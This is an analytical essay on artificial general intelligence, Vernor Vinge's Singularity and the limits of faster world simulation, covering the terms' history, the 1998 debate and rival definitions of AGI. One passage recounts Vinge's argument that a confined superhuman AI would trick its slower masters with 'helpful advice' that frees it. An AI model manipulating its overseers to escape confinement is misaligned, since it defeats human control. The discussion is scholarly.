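# Artificial General Intelligence, Vinge's Singularity and World Simulation

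## What the two terms mean and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people across a broad range of cognitive abilities, though exact definitions differ. The technological Singularity, as the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the term, is the change that follows when technology creates greater-than-human intelligence. People often speak of the two as one event.

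People disagree about whether a machine as capable as a person would be the Singularity. By Vinge's definition it would not be, or not yet, because the machine would have to exceed people. In one loose but common usage, it would be. The best-known set of published dates places such a machine about sixteen years before the Singularity. Much of this disagreement is about what the words mean, and their history helps separate that part from the rest.

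### "Singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or not well-behaved, such as zero for 1/x. The word entered discussions of technology through a conversation between two mathematicians. In *John von Neumann*, a tribute to his late friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a talk about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Beyond it, human affairs could not continue as people had known them. Ulam reports the remark without quotation marks, so the word may be von Neumann's or his own. The remark concerns technology and ways of life in general and does not mention thinking machines.

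Vinge came to the idea by thinking about machine intelligence. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled a scientific panel in 1982 where it occurred to him that if people ever got a human-equivalent intelligence, things would be very different very soon, because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on that panel. In January 1983, the magazine *Omni* published his 900-word piece on the idea, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

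In *Omni*, Vinge took his image from physics, writing that once people had created intelligences greater than their own, history would be as hard to see into as the centre of a black hole. This was also a practical problem for him as a novelist. He complained that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, or else progress would make the world impossible to understand.

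Ten years later, in *Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that he thought von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the word to a much larger public and changed its meaning. His 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity is Near*, defines it as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its impact so deep, that human life changes irreversibly. This is closer to von Neumann's meaning than to Vinge's. Kurzweil argues that people who judge the future by the last few years will underestimate what is coming, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. *The Law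 of Accelerating Returns* calls this habit the "intuitive linear" view. Kurzweil defines the period by its pace of change, but machine intelligence also has a large place in his forecast. He expects it to merge with biological intelligence until most "human" intelligence is non-biological.

Kurzweil treats human-level computer intelligence and the Singularity as separate events, which he expects about sixteen years apart. The publisher's note in his *The Singularity is Nearer* repeats his old prediction that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* reported his date for the Singularity as around 2045.

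Looser usage has erased the distinction between the Singularity and human-level AI. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (2018) points out that some people use "singularity" to mean only the time when AI reaches the human level. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 2011 *New Yorker* article, which credits the idea to Kurzweil and describes the Singularity as the moment when AI becomes as strong as humankind, "if not stronger than". That wording leaves open whether AI must surpass humans or only match them. If matching them is enough, a human-level AI built tomorrow would be the Singularity by definition, and calling it that would not tell us what happens next.

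### "Artificial general intelligence"

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about arms races, almost forty years after Ulam's tribute. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud warned a conference on molecular nanotechnology that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could wreck the military balance between states. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could replace a person in almost any industrial or military task, from running a mine to planning a battle, whether or not they were conscious.

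*Nanotechnology and International Security* also cites Vinge's essay. Gubrud writes that a technological singularity may follow once AI systems reach human-equivalent knowledge and reasoning and can work as engineers on their own improvement. The first paper known to mention AGI therefore already presents AGI as a possible cause of the singularity. Gubrud also doubted that there would be a day when machines drew level with people. He thought AI would probably develop through "varied and unexpected forms" and bypass human equivalence, in which case the machine in the opening question would never be built.

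The term did not spread from Gubrud's paper. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond". Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard of that paper by Gubrud only some years later.

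He was not fond of the phrase, but he liked the alternative "strong AI", which Kurzweil used, even less. It implied that all existing AI was weak, which was an odd description of Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer. Philosophers also already associated the term with John Searle and the question of whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

Goertzel dates the book to 2005. Wang (2007) dates it to 2006 in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that Wang still updates, and treats that year as the start of the research field. About forty researchers attended a workshop in 2006, and yearly conferences began in 2008. Wang writes that for many of these people, AGI was simply the original goal of AI. They added the "G" because "AI" had come to mean programs built for single problems.

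AGI is a kind of system, and also a research field aimed at building one, while the Singularity is a turning point in history. Anyone who equates the two must therefore mean that the system's arrival would be the turning point. The two ideas did share an audience, which probably explains some of the confusion. Wang lists Kurzweil's 2005 book among the popular works that made general-purpose AI a respectable hope again.

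Today many people use "AGI" for large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that some prominent computer scientists have argued that such models are already AGI. Wang treats all such claims as personal opinion until researchers agree on a measure. But anyone who accepts the claim and also holds that AGI and the Singularity are the same event must conclude that the Singularity has already happened.

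### Three schools of Singularity talk

By 2007 the word "Singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained of "Singularity paste". He credited Vinge with coining the word, but Ulam's tribute had already used it, and Vinge only gave it a new sense. More usefully, Yudkowsky's essay sorts discussion of the Singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

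Kurzweil belongs to the school of *accelerating change*. Its core claim is that technological change builds on itself and speeds up, while people expect the future to bring roughly as much change as the past did. Its strong claim is that this change follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions, including AI, will arrive.

Yudkowsky places Vinge in the *event horizon* school, named after the boundary of a black hole. This school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, that technology will soon improve on them, and that the future will then differ in kind from anything before. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because only a mind at least as intelligent as a superhuman one could know what it would do. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. This example does not fully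 support the strong version, because an outcome can be predictable even when the steps to it are not. A spectator who cannot predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat a weak amateur.

The idea of an *intelligence explosion* comes from the statistician I. J. Good, and Yudkowsky counts himself in this school. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim requires each improvement to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.9 of another, a single improvement produces ten in total, including itself, before the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1, the process grows until it meets some physical limit.

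Yudkowsky says the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong event-horizon claim rules out such a prediction. The strong explosion claim also contradicts it, because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors, far ahead of Moore's law.

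Even the core claims could each be true without the others. Technology could keep accelerating for decades with ordinary human minds in charge, which is how Vinge read von Neumann. A laboratory could build a mind greater than any human mind and find that it cannot design a better one, which would bring about the strange future Vinge described without an intelligence explosion. The loop in which each mind designs a better one could also take hold slowly. An explainer by AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, reports that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion "very likely" but expects a gradual transition to superintelligence. It also says that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers no longer use the term much.

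None of the three core claims includes AGI. In Yudkowsky's example of the loop, people with brain-computer interfaces design the next generation of interfaces, and the LessWrong forum's summary of the three schools also allows for genetically altered humans.

The schools would therefore view an AGI built tomorrow differently. For Kurzweil, it would be a milestone on the curve of technological progress, reached a few years early. For Vinge, it would be the last step before the Singularity, and his "very soon" in the 2001 interview suggests a short wait. Followers of Good would ask whether the machine could design a better one, and how much better.

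### Superintelligence, self-improvement and world models

*Superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, whereas AGI in the plain sense only has to match human performance. A superintelligence would have the kind of lead over people in law, physics, cookery and persuasion that a pocket calculator has only in arithmetic.

*Recursive self-improvement* is when AI systems do the work of producing better AI systems, which then do that work better. Similarly, a student who reads a good book on how to study gets more out of the next book, including another book on how to study, though the student's gains soon shrink. If each gain instead comes faster than the last, the process is a *runaway*, another name for Good's intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement can happen without a runaway. People who use the two terms interchangeably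 skip the claim that most needs an argument, which is that each gain will come faster than the last.

A *world model* is anything inside a system that predicts how the world will change, in particular after a given action. A driver who knows that her car will need longer to stop on a wet road has one. *World simulation* is running such a model forward to see what would happen, instead of trying it in the real world. When the same driver is waiting to turn across traffic, she uses her model of cars and roads to picture the turn, sees that the oncoming van would arrive too soon, and stays where she is. This takes her a second and avoids a real trial that could kill someone.

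These last two terms appear early in the Singularity literature. Vinge attributed the speed of human progress to our ability to "conduct what-if's in our heads", and expected machines to do the same much faster. If he was right, whether AGI could bring on the Singularity depends partly on whether a system that counts as AGI can simulate the world.

Two claims can therefore be tested. The first is that AGI and the Singularity are the same event. This is false if either could happen without the other. One might still reliably lead to the other, but that would need separate evidence. The second claim is that AGI, as people define it, does not include the ability to simulate the world. The wording of the definitions only partly settles this, because a definition that never mentions simulation may still require tasks that no system could do without it.

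## Vinge's argument for the Singularity, step by step

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. This prediction is from the conference text of his essay, and *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version in its Winter 1993 issue. In different parts of the essay, he describes a cause, a process that follows from it, and an effect on people's ability to predict. A reader can accept one of these while rejecting the others.

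Much of the useful criticism dates from 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, 1998). Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

### Cause, process and effect

The cause, for Vinge, is the creation by technology of "entities with greater than human intelligence". He lists four ways this could come about:

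- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interface between people and computers could become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect.

Only the waking computer is AI in the usual sense. Vinge calls the routes through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence with tools instead of building a separate mind. He thought this was very likely easier than AI, because AI researchers would have to work out what a mind is before they could build one, while amplification starts with minds that already exist. He guessed that the Internet might bring on the Singularity first. He also thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could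 probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If so, he cannot be using test scores to define superhuman intelligence, and he offers no other measure.

He had hoped that amplification would also be the safer approach, but ended up unsure. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that it could create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that a creature built from scratch might be kinder than one whose ancestors fought with fangs and claws.

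Vinge offers the number of paths as a reason for confidence, but the paths are not independent, which weakens his argument. Three of them rely on better computer hardware, whose steady improvement was his main reason for dating the event between 2005 and 2030. In notes he added in 2003, Vinge conceded that the biological path also depends on hardware, though indirectly. A long stall in hardware progress would therefore set back all four paths.

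Vinge next argues that progress will go much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that there seems "no reason" why this progress should not include making still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He describes "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and imagines people living in the "Post-Human era" a month or two after the runaway begins, or perhaps a day or two. The absence of a reason against this is weak support for it. Most of the support comes from an analogy with evolution.

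As a result, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge says other science-fiction writers had also met the obstacle that careful extrapolation led to something unknowable quite soon.

Taken literally, "unknowable" does not fit the rest of the essay. Its last pages describe the minds beyond the Singularity in some detail, including their ability to copy and merge pieces of themselves and to communicate far faster than speech. Several commentators objected to the word, and Vinge replied with a milder claim, that superhuman minds would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson found it hard to object much to this claim. Vinge added that he never meant anything would become infinite. He liked the term "singularity" because it suggested a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed.

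In an email debate with Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney gave a good reason to prefer it. A butterfly has a crude model of the world in which a large animal is a possible threat, and that model predicts people well enough for the butterfly to keep away from them. So even if we understood posthumans no better than an insect understands us, as people often say, we could expect to get some simple things right about them while missing nearly everything that goes on in their heads.

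Vinge (2007) returned to the stronger claim in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, calling events after the Singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He admitted that this makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. But a definition is not evidence, and his arguments can support only the milder claim of 1998.

### Superhumanity or runaway?

Vinge calls two different things the essence of the Singularity. When he distinguishes his view from von Neumann's, he says the essence is superhumanity. Several pages later, he describes a future in which no machine ever wakes up and says it would lack "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". We can't tell from the later passage which he would choose, because the future it describes has neither superhuman minds nor a runaway.

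Superhumanity could come without a runaway, if the first superhuman mind failed to design a better one. It is harder to imagine a runaway in mental power without superhumanity. Suppose that software copies of human engineers, no cleverer than the originals, design faster chips, move onto them, and then design still faster ones, with each round taking less time than the last. This is a runaway of sorts, but engineers who think a thousand times faster than any person are already superhuman in one of Vinge's senses.

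Vinge's later writing also suggests that the Singularity does not require a runaway. In 1998 he reduced his idea to two points, that superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technology keeps advancing for some years, and that it would make progress harder to understand. Neither point involves a runaway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen commentators, had used the word "Verticality" for an extremely steep rise in the rate of progress, and Vinge called this "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. In his 2003 notes, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. He treated both as forms the Singularity could take.

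Vinge's definition therefore requires only superhuman intelligence, but his forecast also requires a runaway, or at least some large gain in speed. Without one, there is no reason to think that the human era would end "shortly after" the first superhuman mind, or that the rules would change "in the blink of an eye". Hanson recognized this, writing that most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman AI and a world we can hardly picture might come within a billion years. Vinge's radical claim was that the AI would arrive within a few decades and the unimaginable world a few years later, and he had not supplied the analysis needed to support it.

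Hanson gave up about ten days into the email debate. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge would neither elaborate on nor defend his opinions about speed. This is a little unfair, since Vinge did have his simulation argument for speed, though he admitted it was mostly an analogy.

Other writers include in their definitions how superhuman intelligence arises. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to far above human levels, "as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems in turn". If a superhuman mind arose from a slow merger of people and networks and never built a successor, its arrival would meet Vinge's definition but not Chalmers's.

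### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superhumanity while arguing that superhuman machines could not be safely confined. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines so that people could examine their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time. Over some years of his own time, Vinge says, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

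Vinge calls a human-equivalent mind that runs faster than a human's *weakly superhuman*. *Strong superhumanity* means a mind that is better in kind. He imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. He clearly expects the answer to be no, but adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

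The sped-up dog is a fair example of the limits of speed, but it proves less about fast human minds than it seems to. Humans have gained a great deal of insight over a thousand years with brains that hardly changed, because people write down what they learn and the next generation starts from there. A dog living for a thousand years would mostly repeat its first ten. What speed achieves therefore depends on whether a mind can build on its own results, so a sped-up community of human-equivalent scientists would matter much more than a sped-up dog.

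Even so, Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence rested on the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. In the email debate he applied this distinction to uploads, human minds copied into computers. He wrote that uploading in its most conservative form "gives only weak superhumanity": the outside world would see a form of superhumanity, but the uploads would not become much greater within themselves.

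Vinge's idea of a strongly superhuman mind also became less strange over time. By 1998 he found it increasingly plausible that the self-aware part of such a mind might be no deeper than a person. A vast unconscious organisation beneath it would sort and combine information, so the creature would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

Damien Sullivan, another of the 1998 commentators, thought that such creatures already existed. He argued that a chief executive is a person of ordinary depth who makes decisions based on a superhuman amount of earlier processing by other people, and that companies make things no single mind can fully grasp, such as a Boeing 747. He concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the Singularity had already happened, through language, money, writing and law. Vinge himself recalled that someone in a conference audience in 1982 had said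 much the same, placing the event centuries in the past. The objection is awkward for Vinge because he counts networks and their users among the possible superhuman entities, so he needs a reason to exclude large companies. The obvious reason is that a company's thinking still happens in human heads at human speed, but this makes speed more important than he usually allows.

### A world in which the Singularity fails

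Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity might not happen, and he changed his mind about the most likely reason. In 1993 he thought it was inadequate hardware. He reports that researchers at an August 1992 workshop disagreed about how much raw computing power a brain has. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. The majority expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the computers of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

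If that last group were right, Vinge wrote, we might never see a Singularity. Hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for each new generation of chips. Signal processing would be impressive, but no machine would ever "wake up". People would probably see this as a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress", much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

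Ten years later Vinge wrote that this passage had missed the strongest argument against the Singularity, which is that even if computers have all the raw power they need, people might fail to organise the parts into anything superhuman. He offered a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware, or *E* = *k* log *H*. If hardware improves a thousandfold, from a million units to a billion, its base-ten logarithm rises from 6 to 9, so the software's maximum effectiveness rises by only 50%. When Vinge first proposed the law in 1998, he said that he was not claiming it as a true principle and that it did not specify how to measure effectiveness.

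In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) set out an equilibrium between hardware and software as a scenario alongside the Singularity. In the 2007 talk, he explained how software failure could also stop hardware progress. In this scenario, ambitious projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it, customers stop wanting machines that nobody can properly exploit, and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law then fails even though no physical barrier is in sight. He called the period that follows the "Age of Failed Dreams". He still regarded the Singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but when he ranked the possibilities in the 1998 email debate, he put failure through unmanageable complexity second, just behind a very hard takeoff.

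Vinge also said what to watch for. If the creation of large systems remained deterministic "software engineering", he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If builders of very powerful systems turned to non-deterministic, biological approaches, the world was probably headed for the Singularity, and people might soon describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Today's large language models fit the biological description better, since engineers train them on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. That counts against the failure described by Murphy's Counterpoint, but it doesn't show that a runaway will follow.

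### The argument from simulation

Vinge's case for speed rests on one paragraph. He writes that animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, in which "the world acts as its own simulator" and the test of a new trait is whether the animal that has it lives or dies. People can simulate the world in their heads and ask what would happen if they acted differently, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argues that by building machines that run such simulations much faster still, we are entering a regime as different from our past "as we humans are from the lower animals".

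Laid out in premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Natural selection finds out whether a design works only by trying it in the world, which takes generations.
2. People can try designs in their heads, and this is why human progress outran evolution.
3. Machines will run the same kind of trial far faster than brains can.
4. The speed of these trials is what limits the speed of progress.
5. Therefore progress will speed up by something comparable to the jump from animals to people.

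Vinge's argument depends on an unstated premise that the speed of trials limits progress. If something else limits it, machines could run trials a million times faster and progress would barely change.

The premise about natural selection is accurate enough for the comparison. Evolution's trials are slow, but they happen in the world itself, so their results don't depend on a model of it. People can run trials faster in their heads, but they risk getting the wrong result if their picture of the world is mistaken.

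The premise about people is only partly right. Hanson read Vinge as saying that the rate of progress increases with processor speed. He objected that progress sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years up to a century ago, while the processors, human brains, ran at the same speed. If fast trials in the head were the whole explanation, the rate of progress should have jumped once, when modern brains appeared, and then held steady. Finney answered that many factors no doubt influence progress, and that adding powerful computers could still make a difference. Vinge could also say that people's what-ifs became more useful as their knowledge of the world improved. That is a sensible reply, but it explains the speedup by better models of the world, while Vinge's argument depends on faster thinking.

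Machines already run some trials far faster than brains do. Finney cited Deep Blue, which could look at billions of chess positions, and added in support of Vinge that computer simulations can also be larger, more detailed and more realistic than anything a person can hold in mind. Sullivan gave an example closer to Vinge's loop. Chip designers use computers to lay out and simulate a new chip before anyone builds it, so each generation of chips helps to design the next. He doubted that people could have built the chips of 1998 without earlier chips, at least not in two years. A version of the loop was therefore already running, and it had produced steady exponential growth. Sullivan saw no reason why that growth should become an explosion once computers also came up with the ideas.

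Hanson's other objection concerned the premise about limits. Processor speeds had risen enormously over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress, at least as economists usually measure it, by the growth of world output. Finney replied that computers might still be below the threshold at which they would contribute much. If total computing power came to exceed total human brainpower by thousands and then millions of times, and if computers had problem-solving methods as good as ours, problem-solving ability might grow by a similar factor. Hanson accepted this as a plausible way to think about growth. But if total computing power kept growing at the rates of the time, the economy would double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind.

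Hanson's evidence ends in 1998 and covers computers that could calculate quickly but could do little that anyone would call thinking, so it would not have shown a threshold of the kind Finney described. His objection does establish that fast calculation alone had not been enough.

### Where faster simulation helps

Simulation replaces real-world trials only when the model is good enough, and a faster computer does not make the model more accurate. When a prediction is the average of *n* runs of a simulation, its expected squared error is *b*² + *σ*²/*n*, where *b* is the model's built-in bias and *σ* measures the random scatter between runs. More runs reduce the error from scatter but not the bias. For example, with a bias of 5 and a scatter of 50, the typical error is about 7.1 after 100 runs and 5.0 after 100,000, and no further runs will bring it below 5.

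A fast computer can still help indirectly, by letting researchers compare thousands of candidate models with the measurements they already have. This works only if they can use those measurements to distinguish good models from bad ones; otherwise, someone has to collect more measurements.

Chaotic systems set a different limit. Small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially, so even a perfect model eventually goes wrong. If errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless once they have grown a thousandfold, the forecast lasts about ten doublings, or twenty days. A computer a thousand times faster would produce the same twenty-day forecast sooner but wouldn't extend it, and instruments a thousand times more precise would add only another twenty days. Faster computers do let forecasters run many versions with slightly different starting points and estimate the odds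 of each outcome. That is enough for many decisions, although forecasters still can't know which outcome will occur.

Some questions need an experiment in the world, and the experiment takes as long as it takes. If doctors want to know whether a treatment keeps patients alive for five years, and nobody has a model of the human body that they would trust instead, they must wait five years. The effect of such waiting on a whole project is easy to calculate. Take, purely as an illustration, a project in which 90% of the work can move into a simulation that runs 1,000 times faster, while the other 10% must happen in the world at its old pace. The whole project then runs

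1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1000) ≈ 9.9

times faster. A ten-year project would take one year and about three days, and nearly all of that time would go on the physical part. Computer engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law. The result depends far more on the physical share than on the speed of the simulation:

| Share of the work that must happen in the world | Overall gain with simulation 1,000 times faster | Ceiling with infinitely fast simulation |
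|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times | 1,000 times |

Bruce Sterling, a fellow science-fiction writer, made a similar complaint. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2004) account of a talk he gave, he said that computer networks had accelerated wildly while water networks had not, and that the world was still intelligible. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, had raised a related doubt in 1998, suggesting that a "resistive term" would hold the process back. Vinge replied that some barriers we regard as immutable may be our own misconceptions, and that superhuman creatures would probably soon have their own infrastructure. He may be right about the infrastructure, but someone or something would first have to build it in the physical world.

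The calculation understates Vinge's case in one respect, because it holds the physical share fixed. Good simulation can reduce that share. If a laboratory would have built and tested ten designs, and a simulation correctly rejects nine of them in advance, the physical work falls to a tenth of what it was, and the project runs about 92 times faster instead of 9.9. This further gain depends on a model accurate enough to reject the right nine, which brings back the question of where an accurate model comes from. Running experiments side by side also helps, but it does not shorten a single experiment that takes five years.

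A tenfold gain would still be large. It would fit thirty years of progress into three, which most people would find hard to live through. But it would be a single jump to a new pace. A runaway needs continuing gains, so the physical share must keep shrinking too. Mathematics and chess have almost no physical part, and software has little, so Vinge's argument is strongest in those fields. It is weaker for medicine or building power stations, which are closer to what people have in mind when they picture the end of the human era.

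Vinge came close to this point himself in 2007, while discussing dangers such as nuclear war. He said that thinking through scenarios was the best people could do, but that "broad experience" was a better tool for anyone lucky enough to have it. Nobody can work out the risks of a diet by reflection, but the Framingham study, which followed the health of one town's residents for decades, can offer guidance. For the survival of civilisation, we have "essentially one experiment to observe". A faster mind would face the same limit on such questions, at least at first.

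Even where the model is accurate and no experiment is necessary, the human researcher remains a slow step. In the email debate, Sullivan described the modern researcher as a brain that comes up with scenarios and a computer that evaluates them. If the human share of that work is 10%, the same formula applies, and the pair can never go more than ten times faster, however good the computer becomes. To exceed that limit, a machine would have to choose the scenarios and judge the results as well as run the simulations. Vinge's argument about simulation therefore depends on a machine that can think, not just a very fast simulator used by ordinary people.

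## What definitions of AGI require

The definition of AGI determines whether an AGI would be the thinking machine that Vinge's argument requires. Definitions differ on which tasks the system must do, how well it must do them, and whether it must already have its skills or only be able to acquire them.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) maps definitions using this last question as one axis, with "learn" at one end and "do" at the other. Psychologists' definitions of human intelligence also differ on which of these counts for more. A surgeon, for example, can do many things that a bright ten-year-old can't, but the child may pick up a new game faster.

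### Learning unfamiliar tasks

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from ten definitions by psychologists and reduced them to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game or a job. The environment sends back observations and rewards, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

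Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, written as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, written as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
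- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
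- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose the rules of a coin-guessing game take 10 bits to describe and the rules of chess take 30 (both numbers are invented). An agent that earns 90% of the possible reward in the coin game adds 0.9/1,024, or about 0.0009, to its score. Perfect chess adds only about a billionth. Deep Blue therefore scores very low, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward and usually repeats the best one.

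Goldfeder and colleagues object that the measure stresses ability over adaptability. But the agent enters each environment without knowing its rules, so it can't do well across all of them without learning. They also consider the measure infeasible, since no agent with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. That would rule it out as a target, but Legg and Hutter proposed it as a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. They put AIXI at the top, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment.

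For the same reason, nobody can calculate Υ exactly for a real system. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to derive a practical test and called the task "not straightforward". The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Under these weights, an agent that excelled in our complicated world but did badly on toy puzzles would get a poor score.

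A bigger drawback here is that the scale has no mark for human level. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments but didn't know how they would do in complex ones. They suggested that some learning programs might do nearly as well as people.

*On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI researcher François Chollet (2019), defines a system's intelligence by how efficiently it learns, or its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition takes into account what the system knows before it starts (*priors*), the practice it gets (*experience*), and, roughly, how far the new tasks are from anything it has practised (*generalization difficulty*). If two programs start with the same knowledge and end up equally good at a new card game, one after fifty hands and the other after fifty million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

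Chollet ignores skill because developers can produce it by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, uses puzzles that assume only knowledge close to what people are born with. ARC Prize, which runs tests descended from it, adds the threshold that his definition lacks by defining AGI as a system that can "match the learning efficiency of humans". Extensive knowledge and skills are neither necessary nor sufficient to meet that threshold.

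The book that popularised the term AGI also included learning in its definition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the book's requirement that a system be able to learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created.

### Doing what people do

OpenAI's charter takes the opposite approach. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", regardless of how the systems acquired their skills. Outperforming people is a higher bar than matching them, but the charter doesn't specify whether a system must beat the average worker or the best one, or whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* has a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work or autonomy. According to Heise's *OpenAI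 redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 give AGI less weight than the charter did.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind, define five levels of AGI instead of a single threshold in *Position: Levels of AGI*. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of them, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system, which they also call artificial superintelligence, outperforms everyone. In 2023 they classed ChatGPT as Emerging. They considered Competent the best match for many earlier definitions of AGI, but Virtuoso the best match for OpenAI's. People using different definitions could therefore agree about what a system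 can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Morris and colleagues also criticise the charter's economic criterion. They think a system's ability to do a job should be enough, even if law or custom prevents it from doing that job. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object more simply that the iPhone generates billions without being intelligent.

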